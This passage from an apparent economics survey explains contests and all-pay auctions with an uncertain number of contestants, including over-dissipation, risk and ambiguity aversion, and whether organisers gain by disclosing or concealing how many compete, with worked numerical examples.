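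Lim and Matros call this ex-post over-dissipation, meaning that spending exceeds the prize once the number of contestants is settled. It happens without anyone making a mistake, because each contestant chooses an amount to suit the average over all the contests they might be in and can't take it back when the contest turns out to be crowded. The opposite also happens. At q = 0.5, about 3% of active contestants face no rivals and still spend 23.6.

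In large pools, contestants fairly often spend more in total than the prize is worth. Suppose the number of contestants is Poisson with a mean of ten. Each spends 8.9% of the prize, so total spending exceeds the prize when twelve or more take part, which happens in 30% of contests. Average total spending is still only 89% of the prize.

Gu and colleagues note that earlier theorists explained such overspending by assuming that contestants randomise their effort, which they do when returns to effort increase strongly enough. Uncertainty about the number of rivals produces the same overspending with ordinary returns and no randomising. Therefore, if competitors in a single contest spent more than the prize was worth, that is weak evidence that they were irrational.

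### A larger pool of potential contestants

If everyone is certain to take part, adding contestants lowers the effort of each, from 30 with two contestants to 16.7 with six in the example. Münster (2006), in *Contests with an unknown number of contestants*, found that the opposite happens when contestants expect only a small fraction of the pool to be active. More potential contestants then raise individual effort. For a prize of 120:

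| Potential contestants | Effort of each if q = 0.1 | Effort of each if all are certain to take part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| 21 | 22.4 | 5.4 |
| 51 | 17.6 | 2.3 |

When q = 0.1 and there are two potential contestants, an active contestant has a 90% chance of being alone, so it needs little effort. With twenty potential rivals, it will probably face at least one. With fifty, it expects to face five, and dilution outweighs the greater chance of competition.

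The cause is the same as before. A sixth potential contestant is one more rival who will be there with probability q, and what that does to effort depends on whether any of the other four are there. This links the two effects exactly:

effort with n potential contestants − effort with n − 1 = q/(n − 1) × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which effort rises with q when there are n potential contestants. Enlarging the pool therefore raises individual effort if the larger pool is still on the rising side of its peak. A sixth potential contestant raises effort when q is below about 0.43, and a third does so when q is below 0.9. Lim and Matros's results fit this picture. They proved that if effort is plotted against q for two pools of different sizes, the curves cross only once.

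All this assumes that q stays the same as the pool grows. That is reasonable if something outside the contestants' control determines who takes part, such as whether they happen to hear about a job. If people choose whether to enter, a larger pool makes each of them less likely to enter.

In Boosey and colleagues' experiment, those who stay out receive a fixed payment. In equilibrium, people enter just often enough for the average profit from competing to equal that payment. With six potential contestants and a prize of 120, each enters with probability 0.232 when the payment is 48 and 0.771 when it is 6.

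Solving the same condition for other pool sizes shows effort falling as the pool grows, the reverse of Münster's effect. If the payment is 48 and there are two potential contestants, each enters with probability 0.8 and spends 24 if it does. With three, each enters about half the time and spends 21.7. With six, each spends 20.5, and in a very large pool about 19.7. Predicting whether a larger pool of potential rivals will make a contestant work harder therefore requires knowing whether those rivals are also deciding whether to enter.

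### Contestants who dislike risk

Münster also compared contestants who care only about their average gain with contestants who dislike risk. The risk-averse contestants have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their wealth doesn't affect their willingness to take a given gamble. Their utility from wealth w is −e^(−αw), where a higher α means a stronger dislike of risk.

Take a contestant who spends x and wins with probability P. Ignoring initial wealth, which makes no difference here, their expected utility is

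−e^(αx)(1 − bP), where b = 1 − e^(−αV).

At the best x, a little more effort neither raises nor lowers this. In an equilibrium where everyone spends the same amount, that condition gives

effort of each = bA/(α(1 − bW)),

where A is the average of j/(j + 1)² over the possible numbers of rivals and W is the average of 1/(j + 1), which is an active contestant's chance of winning. Risk-neutral contestants spend VA.

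Suppose that αV = 1. Someone this risk-averse would exchange an even chance of winning 120 for about 46 for certain. With six potential contestants, risk aversion raises individual effort from 12.0 to 15.0 when q is 0.1, but lowers it from 23.6 to 18.8 when q is 0.5 and from 16.7 to 11.8 when everyone is certain to take part.

Whether risk aversion raises or lowers effort depends on the chance of winning. Comparing the two formulas shows that it lowers effort when W is below 1/b − 1/(αV), which is 0.58 in this example and always more than one half. Effort makes losing less likely but increases the loss if it happens. For a contestant who will probably be alone, effort works like insurance against a rival turning up. A contestant facing many rivals will probably lose, so more effort mostly means a bigger loss.

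*Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017) finds a similar pattern when two contestants differ in ability. Becoming more risk-averse worsens a contestant's odds unless they already have a large enough advantage. A good chance of having no rivals is a similar advantage.

The abstract of Münster's paper reverses this comparison, saying that risk-averse contestants try less hard than risk-neutral ones if and only if a small share of the pool is likely to be active. This looks like a mistake, because the formula gives lower effort under risk aversion when all potential contestants are active, which is the largest possible share.

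Münster also found that a larger pool of potential contestants can raise individual effort under both risk neutrality and risk aversion, but is more likely to do so under risk neutrality. This holds in the example, where a third potential contestant raises the effort of risk-neutral contestants whenever q is below 0.9, but raises the effort of risk-averse contestants with αV = 1 only when q is below about 0.72.

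### When nobody knows the odds

A contestant may not know q or any other odds for the number of rivals. Economists call this ambiguity, to distinguish it from risk, where the odds are known. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat the two differently. In a standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

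One approach is to assume that people consider a range of possible odds and make the choice whose lowest average payoff across that range is highest. Levin and Ozdenoren used this rule in *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders*. In a first-price auction, more bidders always make a bidder worse off, so a bidder who plans for the worst assumes there are many rivals and usually bids more.

Levin and Ozdenoren found that such bidders would prefer the seller to reveal how many people are bidding, but a seller who is less pessimistic than the bidders would prefer to conceal it. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders don't care whether the number is revealed, because their best bid is what the object is worth to them, however many others are bidding. The bidders therefore prefer the second-price auction, and the less pessimistic seller prefers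 the first-price one.

There seems to be no equivalent study of contests, where research on ambiguity has dealt with other unknowns. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* considers contestants who don't know what the prize is worth to their rivals or what effort costs those rivals. In *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes*, Deck, Hathaway and colleagues study contestants who are unsure of the value of the prize itself.

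The closest work is *Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018), in which contestants know how many rivals they have but not how much those rivals will spend. Each contestant has a best guess but doesn't fully trust it, so they give some extra weight to the best and worst cases. Pessimists put most of this extra weight on the worst case, and optimists on the best.

With two contestants who value the prize equally, Kelsey and Melkonyan found that ambiguity lowers effort for optimists and pessimists alike. The best reply in a lottery contest explains why. If the prize is worth V and rivals spend Y in total, the best reply is √(VY) − Y. This is highest when Y = V/4, which is what a single rival spends in the equilibrium without ambiguity. An optimist thinks the rival might spend much less than this, so extra effort seems unnecessary, while a pessimist thinks the rival might spend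 much more, so it seems hopeless.

With more contestants, the rivals' total effort is above V/4, and optimism can raise a contestant's effort. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, the prize is 100 and contestants believe that each rival will spend between 5 and 100. If they put 10% of the extra weight on the worst case, ambiguity raises effort with 4 to 16 contestants. If they put 40% on it, the range shrinks to 5 to 9 contestants.

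### Planning for the worst number of rivals

Levin and Ozdenoren's rule for auctions applies directly to a lottery contest with an unknown number of rivals. For any given effort, more rivals mean a lower chance of winning, so a contestant who plans for the worst acts as if the largest possible number will turn up. Planning this way leads bidders in an auction to bid more, but it can either raise or lower a contestant's effort, because individual effort is highest against one rival.

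Suppose that a contestant doesn't know whether they have no rivals or one. At even odds they would spend half of V/4, which is V/8. If everyone plans for the worst, they all assume that there is a rival and spend V/4, twice as much. Now suppose that the doubt is between one rival and nine. At even odds, each would spend the average of 0.25V and 0.09V, or 0.17V. Planning for nine rivals cuts this to 0.09V. Here are these and some other cases for a prize worth 100, where the odds are those of a contestant who is already active:

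| Possible numbers of rivals | Effort if all are equally likely | Effort when planning for the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 1 or 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Any number from 0 to 3 | 16.5 | 18.75 |
| Any number from 0 to 9 | 13.8 | 9 |

Planning for the worst raises a contestant's effort when the main alternative is having no rivals, and lowers it when the main alternative is having a few. If every number of rivals from zero to some maximum is equally likely, planning for the worst raises effort when the maximum is three or less and lowers it when the maximum is four or more.

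By the same reasoning, contestants who know the size of the pool but not q plan for the highest q they consider possible. With six potential contestants and a prize of 120, they spend 22.6 if they think q is between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 19.0 if they are sure it is 0.2. If they think q is between 0.4 and 0.8, they spend 19.5, compared with 22.5 if they are sure it is 0.6.

Shared pessimism about the number of rivals can benefit contestants, though it never benefits bidders in a first-price auction. If one rival and nine are equally likely, an active contestant wins 30% of the time. With a prize of 100, contestants make an average profit of 21 if they all plan for nine rivals, compared with 13 if they use the true odds. But when no rival and one rival are equally likely, pessimism lowers average profit from 62.5 to 50.

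Few people are likely to consider only the worst case. In Kelsey and Melkonyan's model, a contestant puts some weight on the worst case and the rest on the best, so effort lies between the levels for those two cases. A contestant who is unsure whether there is one rival or nine, and gives the worst case a weight of 0.8, spends 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 25 = 12.2. An optimist who gives it a weight of 0.2 spends 21.8.

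But a contestant who believed that nine rivals were 80% likely would also spend 12.2, so effort alone cannot distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from a pessimistic estimate of them. A researcher has to measure attitudes to unknown odds separately, as Boosey and colleagues did by offering participants choices between sure payments and gambles before the contest began.

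## Does telling contestants the number change how hard they compete?

A company filling one post knows how many people have applied, but the applicants usually don't. It could tell them the number before they start on a work sample, or conceal it. More generally, a contest organiser who wants to maximise expected total effort can commit in advance to disclosing or concealing the number of active contestants. Lim and Matros proved that in the plain lottery contest with binomial participation, expected total effort is the same under both policies.

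### Why average effort stays the same

Under disclosure, each of k contestants spends bₖ = V(k − 1)/k². This amount also measures how strongly the contest rewards effort, because when all k contestants spend x, a contestant who spends one more unit raises their expected prize by bₖ/x.

Under concealment, the average of these gains must equal the cost of the unit, so each contestant spends the average bₖ, weighted by a participant's odds:

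x = Σ (kpₖ/μ) · bₖ.

An active contestant also spends that sum on average under disclosure. Multiplying it by the expected number of contestants, μ, gives average total effort, which is therefore the same under both policies. The proof does not depend on the binomial model, so the result holds for any odds.

Disclosure does change which contests the effort goes to. For a prize worth 100, with equal odds of the two possible numbers:

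| Possible numbers | Policy | Total effort in the smaller contest | Total effort in the larger contest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | Disclose | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 1 or 3 | Conceal | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 or 4 | Disclose | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 2 or 4 | Conceal | 41.7 | 83.3 | 62.5 |

An organiser who needs some work done every time should conceal the number of contestants if there might be only one, because a contestant who knows they are alone does nothing. If there are always either two or four contestants, disclosing the number gives a higher minimum amount of work.

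The loss of effort in Myerson and Wärneryd's theorem therefore comes from variation in the number of contestants, not from their ignorance of it. When there may be two or four contestants, average total effort is 4.2 lower than when there are certain to be three, whether or not the organiser reveals the number. To avoid this loss, the organiser would have to make the number less variable, for example by keeping a reserve list to replace people who drop out.

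Contestants have no reason to prefer either policy in advance, because they win equally often and spend the same on average under both, which makes their average profit the same. When there are either one or three contestants, for example, an active contestant's profit averages 33.3 under both policies. Under disclosure, it averages 100 when the contestant is alone and 11.1 against two rivals. Under concealment, it averages 83.3 when the contestant is alone and 16.7 against two rivals.

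### When disclosure does matter

The proof works because effort in the plain lottery contest is proportional to bₖ. If effort responds to bₖ in some other way, average effort under disclosure no longer equals the effort contestants would choose for the average bₖ.

Jiao (2011), in *Essays on Contests Design with Stochastic Entry and Information Disclosure*, gives the condition that decides which policy is better, a result published the same year with Qiang Fu and Jingfeng Lu. Suppose that effort x earns a contestant a weight of f(x) in the draw, where f is the impact function. When all k contestants spend x, one more unit of effort adds bₖ · f′(x)/f(x) to the expected prize, where f′ is the slope of f. Setting this equal to 1 gives

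f(x)/f′(x) = bₖ.

H(x) denotes the left-hand side. Each contestant chooses the x at which H(x) equals the actual bₖ if the number of contestants is disclosed, or the average bₖ if it is concealed.

If H is concave (its curve bends downwards), effort rises faster and faster as bₖ increases. Disclosure makes bₖ vary around its average, and the extra effort when bₖ is high outweighs the lost effort when it is low, so disclosure raises average effort. If H is convex (its curve bends upwards), effort rises more and more slowly, and concealment gives the higher average. Jiao compares this with attitudes to risk: contestants who care only about their average gain act as if they liked variation in the first case and disliked it in the second.

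Here is how the condition works for a prize worth 1 and equal odds of one or three contestants:

| Impact function f(x) | H(x) | Average total effort if disclosed | Average total effort if concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ − 1 | 1 − e⁻ˣ (concave) | 0.377 | 0.365 |
| x | x (straight) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| ln(1 + x) | (1 + x) ln(1 + x) (convex) | 0.304 | 0.310 |

For Tullock's version, f(x) = xʳ, H is the straight line x/r, so disclosure makes no difference for any r low enough that contestants don't randomise. Jiao also shows that H is a straight line only if f is a constant times a power of x, so Tullock's family contains the only impact functions for which disclosure makes no difference for all odds.

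The differences in the table are modest, and they nearly disappear when every contestant is sure to have a rival. With the first impact function, disclosure raises effort by 3.4% when the number of contestants is either one or three, but by only 0.3% when it is either two or four. The strength of the incentive, bₖ, changes far more between one contestant and three than between two and four.

### Rising costs of effort

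A more familiar reason for neutrality to fail is that each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. The sixtieth hour of work in a week is harder for most people than the tenth. If effort e has cost c(e) in a lottery contest, each contestant increases effort until e · c′(e) = bₖ, where c′(e) is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort.

If the prize is worth 100, effort e costs e², and one or three contestants are equally likely, the condition becomes 2e² = bₖ. When the number is disclosed, a lone contestant makes no effort and each of three contestants makes an effort of 3.33, so total effort averages 5. When the number is concealed, every contestant makes an effort of 2.89 and the total averages 5.77, about 15% more. If two or four contestants are equally likely instead, concealment raises the average total by only 0.2%.

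Contestants bear the same average cost of effort whether or not they are told the number. A contestant who knows it bears a cost of 11.1 three times in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 8.33. One who doesn't know it bears 8.33 every time. For the same average cost, steady effort produces a higher average than effort that swings between nothing and a lot. The organiser therefore gains from concealing the number, and the contestants lose nothing on average.

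Noisy tournaments, where luck adds to effort, need a stronger condition. An extra unit of effort is still worth bₖ to a contestant whatever level of effort everyone is making, but bₖ now depends on the distribution of luck. Contestants raise their effort until its marginal cost, c′(e), equals bₖ. Ryvkin and Drugov show that the better policy therefore depends on the third derivative of cost, c‴, which is positive if marginal cost rises at an increasing rate. Concealing the number produces more effort on average if c‴ is positive, and disclosing it does if c‴ is negative. If cost is quadratic, c‴ is zero and the policy makes no difference.

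The distribution of luck affects how much disclosure matters but not which policy is better. If luck is uniformly distributed and there are always at least two contestants, disclosure doesn't matter because contestants have no use for the information.

The policy that produces more effort can differ between the two kinds of contest even when the cost function is the same. Suppose that effort costs e^1.5 and there are one or three contestants with equal odds. Concealing the number raises total effort by 10% in the lottery contest, while disclosing it raises total effort by a third in a noisy tournament with enough luck for an equilibrium to exist. For costs of the form e^α, concealment produces more effort when α is above 1 in the lottery contest and above 2 in the tournament. The threshold is lower in the lottery contest because luck there multiplies effort, so the gain from one more unit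 of effort shrinks as everyone works harder.

Ryvkin and Drugov summarise the condition on H backwards in both the 2019 working paper and the published article. They write that disclosure is the better policy when H is convex. Their own proposition implies that concealment is better in that case, because they translate H into a marginal cost, and a convex marginal cost favours concealment.

They also treat the condition on H as a special case of their own, but the two conditions are stated in different units of effort. The lottery contest with a cost of e² is equivalent to one in which a contestant spends x = e² in money and gets a weight of √x in the draw. That is a Tullock contest with r = ½, so disclosure leaves the total money spent unchanged, at 16.7 on average. But it lowers the total of e from 5.77 to 5. So whether disclosure matters can depend on whether the organiser cares about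 what contestants spend or what their spending produces.

All-pay auctions follow a similar rule. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev (2015), in *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Stochastic Entry*, found that convex bidding costs favour concealing the number of bidders, while concave costs favour disclosing it.

### Telling contestants only part of the truth

An organiser could also announce a range, such as "fewer than five". Jiao considered every way of dividing the possible numbers into consecutive ranges and announcing only the range that contains the actual number. Merging two neighbouring ranges replaces two values of the incentive with their average. As before, this lowers effort if H is concave, so the organiser should announce the exact number, and raises effort if H is convex, so the organiser should announce nothing. In Tullock contests, every way of drawing the ranges gives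 the same average effort.

*The optimal disclosure policy in contests with stochastic entry* (Feng and Lu, 2016) uses Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone with information can influence others by committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The rule can involve chance. For example, the organiser might always announce the number when there are two contestants, but only half the time when there are three. Jiao's averaging argument extends to these rules, because any public message leaves contestants with some average incentive, and a more informative rule spreads those averages out. Random messages therefore can't beat full disclosure when H is concave or full concealment when H is convex.

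A partial announcement can be best when effort responds to incentives in a less regular way. Suppose that a prize is worth 100, everyone who enters gets a weight of 10 in the draw for free, and nobody can add more than 10 through effort. A contestant then makes an effort of bₖ − 10, but never less than 0 or more than 10. Let active contestants think it equally likely that there are one, two or five of them. Their average effort is:

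| What the organiser announces | Effort if alone | Effort with two | Effort with five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact number | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Only whether anyone is alone | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Nothing | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Contestants who know that they have rivals, but not how many, work as hard as they can. The organiser does better by assuring contestants that they have rivals while hiding the number, because the possibility of being alone, with nothing to gain from effort, discourages them.

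### An organiser who can't keep a promise

To conceal the number of contestants, an organiser must stay silent even when disclosing it would raise effort. Lim and Matros showed that an organiser who sees the number before deciding whether to disclose it always discloses it.

Suppose a plain lottery contest has up to four active contestants and a prize worth 100, and the organiser can stay silent about the number but can't lie, perhaps because contestants can check the list of entries. An organiser who sees two contestants will announce it, because they then spend 25 each, more than they would under any other belief about the number. Contestants who hear nothing can therefore rule out two. The most they might then spend is 22.2 each, which is what they would spend if they knew there were three, so an organiser who sees three announces that too. An organiser who sees four then does the same.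 Only a lone contestant ever hears nothing, so a contestant who hears nothing infers that there are no rivals and makes no effort.

According to Jiao, this process, called unravelling, happens whatever the impact function, because H always rises with effort, so a stronger incentive always means more effort. The order in which organisers announce their numbers can differ in a noisy tournament. If luck is distributed so that having more rivals makes each contestant try harder, the organiser with the most contestants gains the most from announcing the number.

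In the plain lottery contest, unravelling doesn't change average total effort, because disclosure and concealment are equally good on average. It harms an organiser who would benefit from concealment. In the example with a cost of e² and one or three contestants, an organiser who promises to stay silent raises average total effort from 5 to 5.77. But when three contestants turn up, the organiser could raise their total effort from 8.66 to 10 by announcing the number. If contestants expect the organiser to do so, they will treat silence as a sign that they are alone, and the average will fall back to 5.

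Jiao suggests some ways to make the promise believable. The organiser could have a notary certify the rules or let an independent body run the contest. An organiser who holds the contest repeatedly also has a reputation to protect. In the example, an organiser who breaks the promise gains 1.34 once, but loses 0.77 on average in every later contest if contestants never trust the organiser again. Breaking the promise is then worthwhile only if the organiser cares little about the future.

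The assumption that the organiser can't lie also matters. In the plain lottery contest, an organiser whose announcements nobody could check would always want to claim that there were two contestants. Contestants would learn nothing from that claim, so they would behave as they do when the number is concealed.

### When some contestants are likelier to turn up

Neutrality also depends on the contestants being alike. *Disclosure policy in Tullock contests with asymmetric stochastic entry* (Fu, Lu and Zhang, 2016) studied two potential contestants who value the prize differently and have different chances of taking part. It found that the better policy is whichever makes the competition more balanced.

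The plain lottery contest shows how. Let the contestants value the prize at V₁ and V₂ and take part independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If they know that both are active, they compete with prizes worth V₁ and V₂. If they don't know, effort helps the first contestant only when the second is there, so the first acts as if the prize were worth q₂V₁, and the second acts as if it were worth q₁V₂. Solving for equilibrium under both policies gives

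average total effort if concealed ÷ average total effort if disclosed = q₁q₂(V₁ + V₂)²/(q₂V₁ + q₁V₂)².

When the two contestants are equally likely to take part, the ratio is 1, even if they value the prize differently. When they value the prize equally but one is likelier to take part, the ratio is below 1 and disclosure is better. Concealing the number would make an even contest lopsided, because the contestant who is likelier to take part has less reason than the other to expect a rival.

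When contestants value the prize differently, concealing how many are competing can offset the difference. Suppose one contestant values the prize at 100 and takes part 80% of the time, while the other values it at 50 and takes part 40% of the time. Under concealment, the first holds back a little because the rival is often absent, while the second has reason to expect competition. Both act as if the prize were worth 40, and average total effort is 12, compared with 10.7 under disclosure.

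If the contestant who values the prize at 100 instead takes part only 40% of the time, concealment widens the gap between the two contestants. They then act as if the prize were worth 80 to one and 20 to the other, and average total effort drops to 7.7, while it is still 10.7 under disclosure. An organiser therefore needs to know whether the contestants who value the prize most are also the most likely to take part. In this example, getting that wrong matters more than the curvature of costs did in most of the earlier examples.

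### When entering is costly

In the models so far, chance decides who takes part. In *Contests with endogenous entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2014), potential contestants choose whether to enter. Entering has a fixed cost, which doesn't affect their chance of winning. A research company, for example, might have to buy laboratory equipment or turn down other projects before it can start. If the cost is so high that they can't all enter profitably, each enters with a probability that makes entrants break even on average.

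Disclosure doesn't change how many contestants enter a lottery contest where effort e costs e^α, as long as they don't randomise their effort, because the average cost of effort is the same under both policies. Take two potential contestants, a prize worth 100, an entry cost of 50 and an effort cost of e². Each enters with probability 0.8 under either policy. Before paying the entry cost, an entrant under disclosure makes a profit of 100 when alone and 37.5 against a rival, or 50 on average. Under concealment, an entrant wins 60 on average and has an effort cost of 10, which also leaves 50. But average total effort is higher under concealment, at 5.06 compared with 4.53 under disclosure.

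In an earlier draft, *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry*, Fu, Jiao and Lu (2011) attribute the advantage of concealment to the combination of costly entry and convex effort costs. But convex costs are enough on their own, because concealment would raise effort by the same 12% if chance made each contestant active 80% of the time.

Fu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on total effort, which explains why an organiser facing convex costs loses nothing by ruling out disclosure. Suppose that each of N potential contestants enters with probability q and pays D to do so. Someone wins the prize unless nobody enters, so contestants receive [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]V between them on average and pay NqD in entry costs. They can't spend more than the difference on effort without making a loss. With convex costs, this budget buys the most effort if every entrant always makes the same effort,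 which gives

total effort ≤ (Nq)^(1 − 1/α) · ([1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]V − NqD)^(1/α).

Disclosure makes effort vary with the number of entrants, so disclosure can't reach the limit when α is above 1 and the number of entrants is uncertain. Concealment reaches the limit exactly in the example with two potential contestants.

The organiser may gain more by changing who can enter than by choosing what to tell them. Extra potential contestants can add to the total spent on entry costs, which leaves less for effort. Fu and colleagues give an example with twenty potential contestants, a prize worth 10, an entry cost of 1.1 and an effort cost of e^1.5. If the organiser can also adjust how strongly effort affects the chance of winning, it does best by inviting only three. All three then enter for certain, so the organiser has nothing to disclose or conceal, and total effort is 5.13. Inviting four would make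 entry random again and lower total effort slightly, to 5.11.

With a steeper effort cost of e³, the organiser should invite seven contestants, because spreading the effort over more people reduces its total cost by more. Each enters with probability 0.87, so the number of entrants stays uncertain and the organiser still benefits from concealing it. If effort costs are linear, the organiser should invite two.

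## What if the highest effort always wins, or only the best entry counts?

In an all-pay auction, as in the plain lottery contest, telling contestants how many are competing doesn't change average total effort if each unit of effort costs one unit of money and all contestants are equally likely to take part. But many organisers don't care about total effort. A company that asks five studios to design a logo will use only one of the designs, so it cares about the winning bid, meaning the winner's effort. The winning bid does depend on whether contestants know how many are competing.

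### Two potential bidders

Take two potential bidders, each active with probability q, and a prize worth V to both.

If the organiser discloses the number, a lone bidder wins with a bid of zero. When both are active, they randomise. Let F(x) be the chance that the rival bids less than x, so that a bid of x earns V · F(x) − x on average. A bidder will randomise only over bids that earn the same amount, and here that amount is zero, so F(x) = x/V. Each bid is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and V. It averages V/2, and the higher of the two bids averages 2V/3. Both bidders are active with probability q², which gives

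total effort = q²V, winning bid = (2/3)q²V.

If the organiser conceals the number, a bid of x also wins when the rival is absent, so it earns V(1 − q + qF(x)) − x. A bid of zero wins only when the rival is absent and earns V(1 − q). Setting the two equal gives F(x) = x/(qV), so bids are spread evenly between 0 and qV and average qV/2. With 2q active bidders on average, total effort is again q²V. The winning bid averages 2qV/3 when both are active and qV/2 when only one is, so

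winning bid = q² · 2qV/3 + 2q(1 − q) · qV/2 = q²V(1 − q/3).

For a prize worth 100 and q = 0.5, the averages are:

| Active bidders | Chance | Total effort if disclosed | Winning bid if disclosed | Total effort if concealed | Winning bid if concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Two | 25% | 100 | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Average | | 25 | 16.7 | 25 | 20.8 |

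Concealment gives a higher winning bid because a lone bidder who doesn't know they are alone still bids. Under disclosure, all the effort goes into contests between two bidders, and the third of it that comes from the loser is wasted. Under concealment, half the effort comes from lone bidders, and none of that half is wasted.

Concealing the number of bidders raises the winning bid by a fraction (1 − q)/2, where q is the probability that a bidder takes part. The increase is nearly a half when bidders rarely take part and zero when they always do.

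Uncertainty about the number of rivals also gives bidders a reason to take part. If at least two bidders with the same stakes are certain to compete, none of them can expect a profit. Lewenberg, Lev and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions*, showed that when each of n potential bidders is active with probability q, an active bidder's expected profit is V(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the value of the prize times the chance of having no rivals. This expected profit is the same whether or not the number of active bidders is disclosed.

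### More bidders

With three or more potential bidders, the better policy for the winning bid depends on how many are likely to turn up. If k ≥ 2 bidders turn up and know k, their total effort averages V, the value of the prize, whatever k is. But the losers' share of that effort grows with k, so the winning bid falls. If all the bidders randomise in the same way, it averages Vk/(2k − 1). For a prize worth 100, that is 66.7 with two bidders, 60 with three and 57.1 with four, and it approaches 50 as k grows.

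Disclosure therefore has an advantage only when there are more than two potential bidders. It keeps total effort at V in every contest with at least two bidders, while under concealment total effort grows with the number who turn up. Concealment puts more of the effort into crowded contests, where more of it is wasted. But it also gets effort from lone bidders. Which effect matters more depends on how often a bidder is alone.

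For the concealed case, Lewenberg and colleagues derived

winning bid = V · [n/(2n − 1) + (n − 1)(1 − q)²ⁿ⁻¹/(2n − 1) − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹].

Comparing this with the average of Vk/(2k − 1) shows that with three potential bidders, concealment is better when q is below about 0.78 and disclosure is better above that. With six potential bidders, the threshold is about 0.38. At both thresholds, the organiser expects about 2.3 bidders.

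Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Population uncertainty and revealing contestants*, found the same pattern for Poisson numbers. Total effort is the same under both policies, but the winner pays more under disclosure if the expected number of bidders is large, and more under concealment if it is small. With a common prize and a mean of λ bidders, the concealed winning bid is V(1 − e^(−λ))²/2. For a prize worth 100:

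| Mean number of bidders | Total effort | Winning bid if disclosed | Winning bid if concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 80.1 | 48.1 | 45.1 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 54.5 | 49.3 |

The switch comes at a mean of about 2.1. Announcing the number makes little difference to an organiser who expects two bidders, but one who expects five gains about a tenth by doing so.

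Bidders may also value the prize differently. Chen (2020), in *Disclosure policies in research contests with stochastic entry*, allowed for this and found that with more than two potential bidders, concealing the number of competitors leads to a higher winning bid if bidders are unlikely to take part. Disclosing the number leads to a higher winning bid if they are likely both to take part and to value the prize highly. The condition on how they value the prize makes sense, because a bidder who places almost no value on it might as well be absent. If most bidders are like that, they learn little about how many serious rivals they face from an announcement that six people are competing.

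Attracting more bidders doesn't always help an organiser who wants one good entry. Lewenberg and colleagues write that when the number of participants is concealed, the winning bid always rises with the number of potential bidders, but their formula contradicts this. When everyone is certain to take part, it gives a winning bid of 66.7 with two bidders and 60 with three. When each potential bidder takes part with probability 0.5, the winning bid peaks at 52.6 with eight potential bidders and then declines slowly towards 50.

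The same pattern appears in the plain lottery contest, where all active contestants make the same effort, which is therefore also the best effort. If the contest is equally likely to have one or three contestants, the best effort averages 16.7 under concealment and 11.1 under disclosure. If it is equally likely to have two or four, the best effort averages 20.8 under concealment and 21.9 under disclosure. An organiser who wants one excellent entry should therefore conceal the number of contestants mainly when a contestant might be alone.

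### Costs that curve, and limits on bids

Total effort, too, can depend on disclosure if costs are curved. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev's rule for all-pay auctions is to conceal the number of bidders if costs are convex and disclose it if they are concave. The rule allows for bidders with private information about what the prize is worth, which also affects how likely they are to take part. Later papers disagree about the direction of this result. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) reports the reverse, that disclosure lowers total effort if and only if costs are concave.

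A short derivation settles it. A bidder's profit depends only on the chance of winning and the cost of the bid, so we can treat bidders as choosing a cost c(b) rather than a bid b. Consider a bidder who values the prize at a given amount, and let bₖ be their bid when they know that there are k bidders. If they don't know k, the gain from outbidding a few more possible rivals is the average of the gains at each k, weighted by a participant's odds. The cost they are willing to bear is therefore also an average:

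c(b) = average of c(bₖ).

As in the lottery contest, this makes b higher than the average bₖ if c is convex, which favours concealment, and lower if c is concave, which favours disclosure. Chen, Jiang and Knyazev's own abstract therefore states the result in the correct direction.

In the example with two potential bidders and a common prize, let a bid of b cost b^α. Then

total effort if concealed ÷ total effort if disclosed = q^(1/α − 1).

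With q = 0.5, concealing the number of contestants raises total effort by 41% when a bid of b costs b² and halves it when the bid costs √b. The same formula holds in the lottery contest with two potential contestants and costs of this form, as long as the contestants don't randomise their effort. So the effect of curved costs needn't depend on whether the highest effort is certain to win.

A limit on bids, such as a spending cap or a maximum length for submissions, works like an extremely convex cost. In *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Bid Caps and Stochastic Entry*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied such limits when chance decides who takes part. Suppose there are two potential bidders, the prize is worth 100, q is 0.5 and the highest permitted bid is 20. Each bidder then bids 20 whenever they might have a rival. Under concealment, this applies to every active bidder,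 and total effort averages 20. Under disclosure, lone bidders bid nothing, and the cap prevents bidders with a rival from bidding more to compensate, so total effort averages only 10.

This advantage of concealment depends on bidders being indifferent to risk. Wang and Liu (2023) found in *Disclosure policies in all‐pay auctions with bid caps and stochastic entry* that disclosure is sometimes better if bidders dislike risk. Whether it is better depends on factors including the number of potential bidders and how likely they are to take part.

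### When contestants choose among several contests

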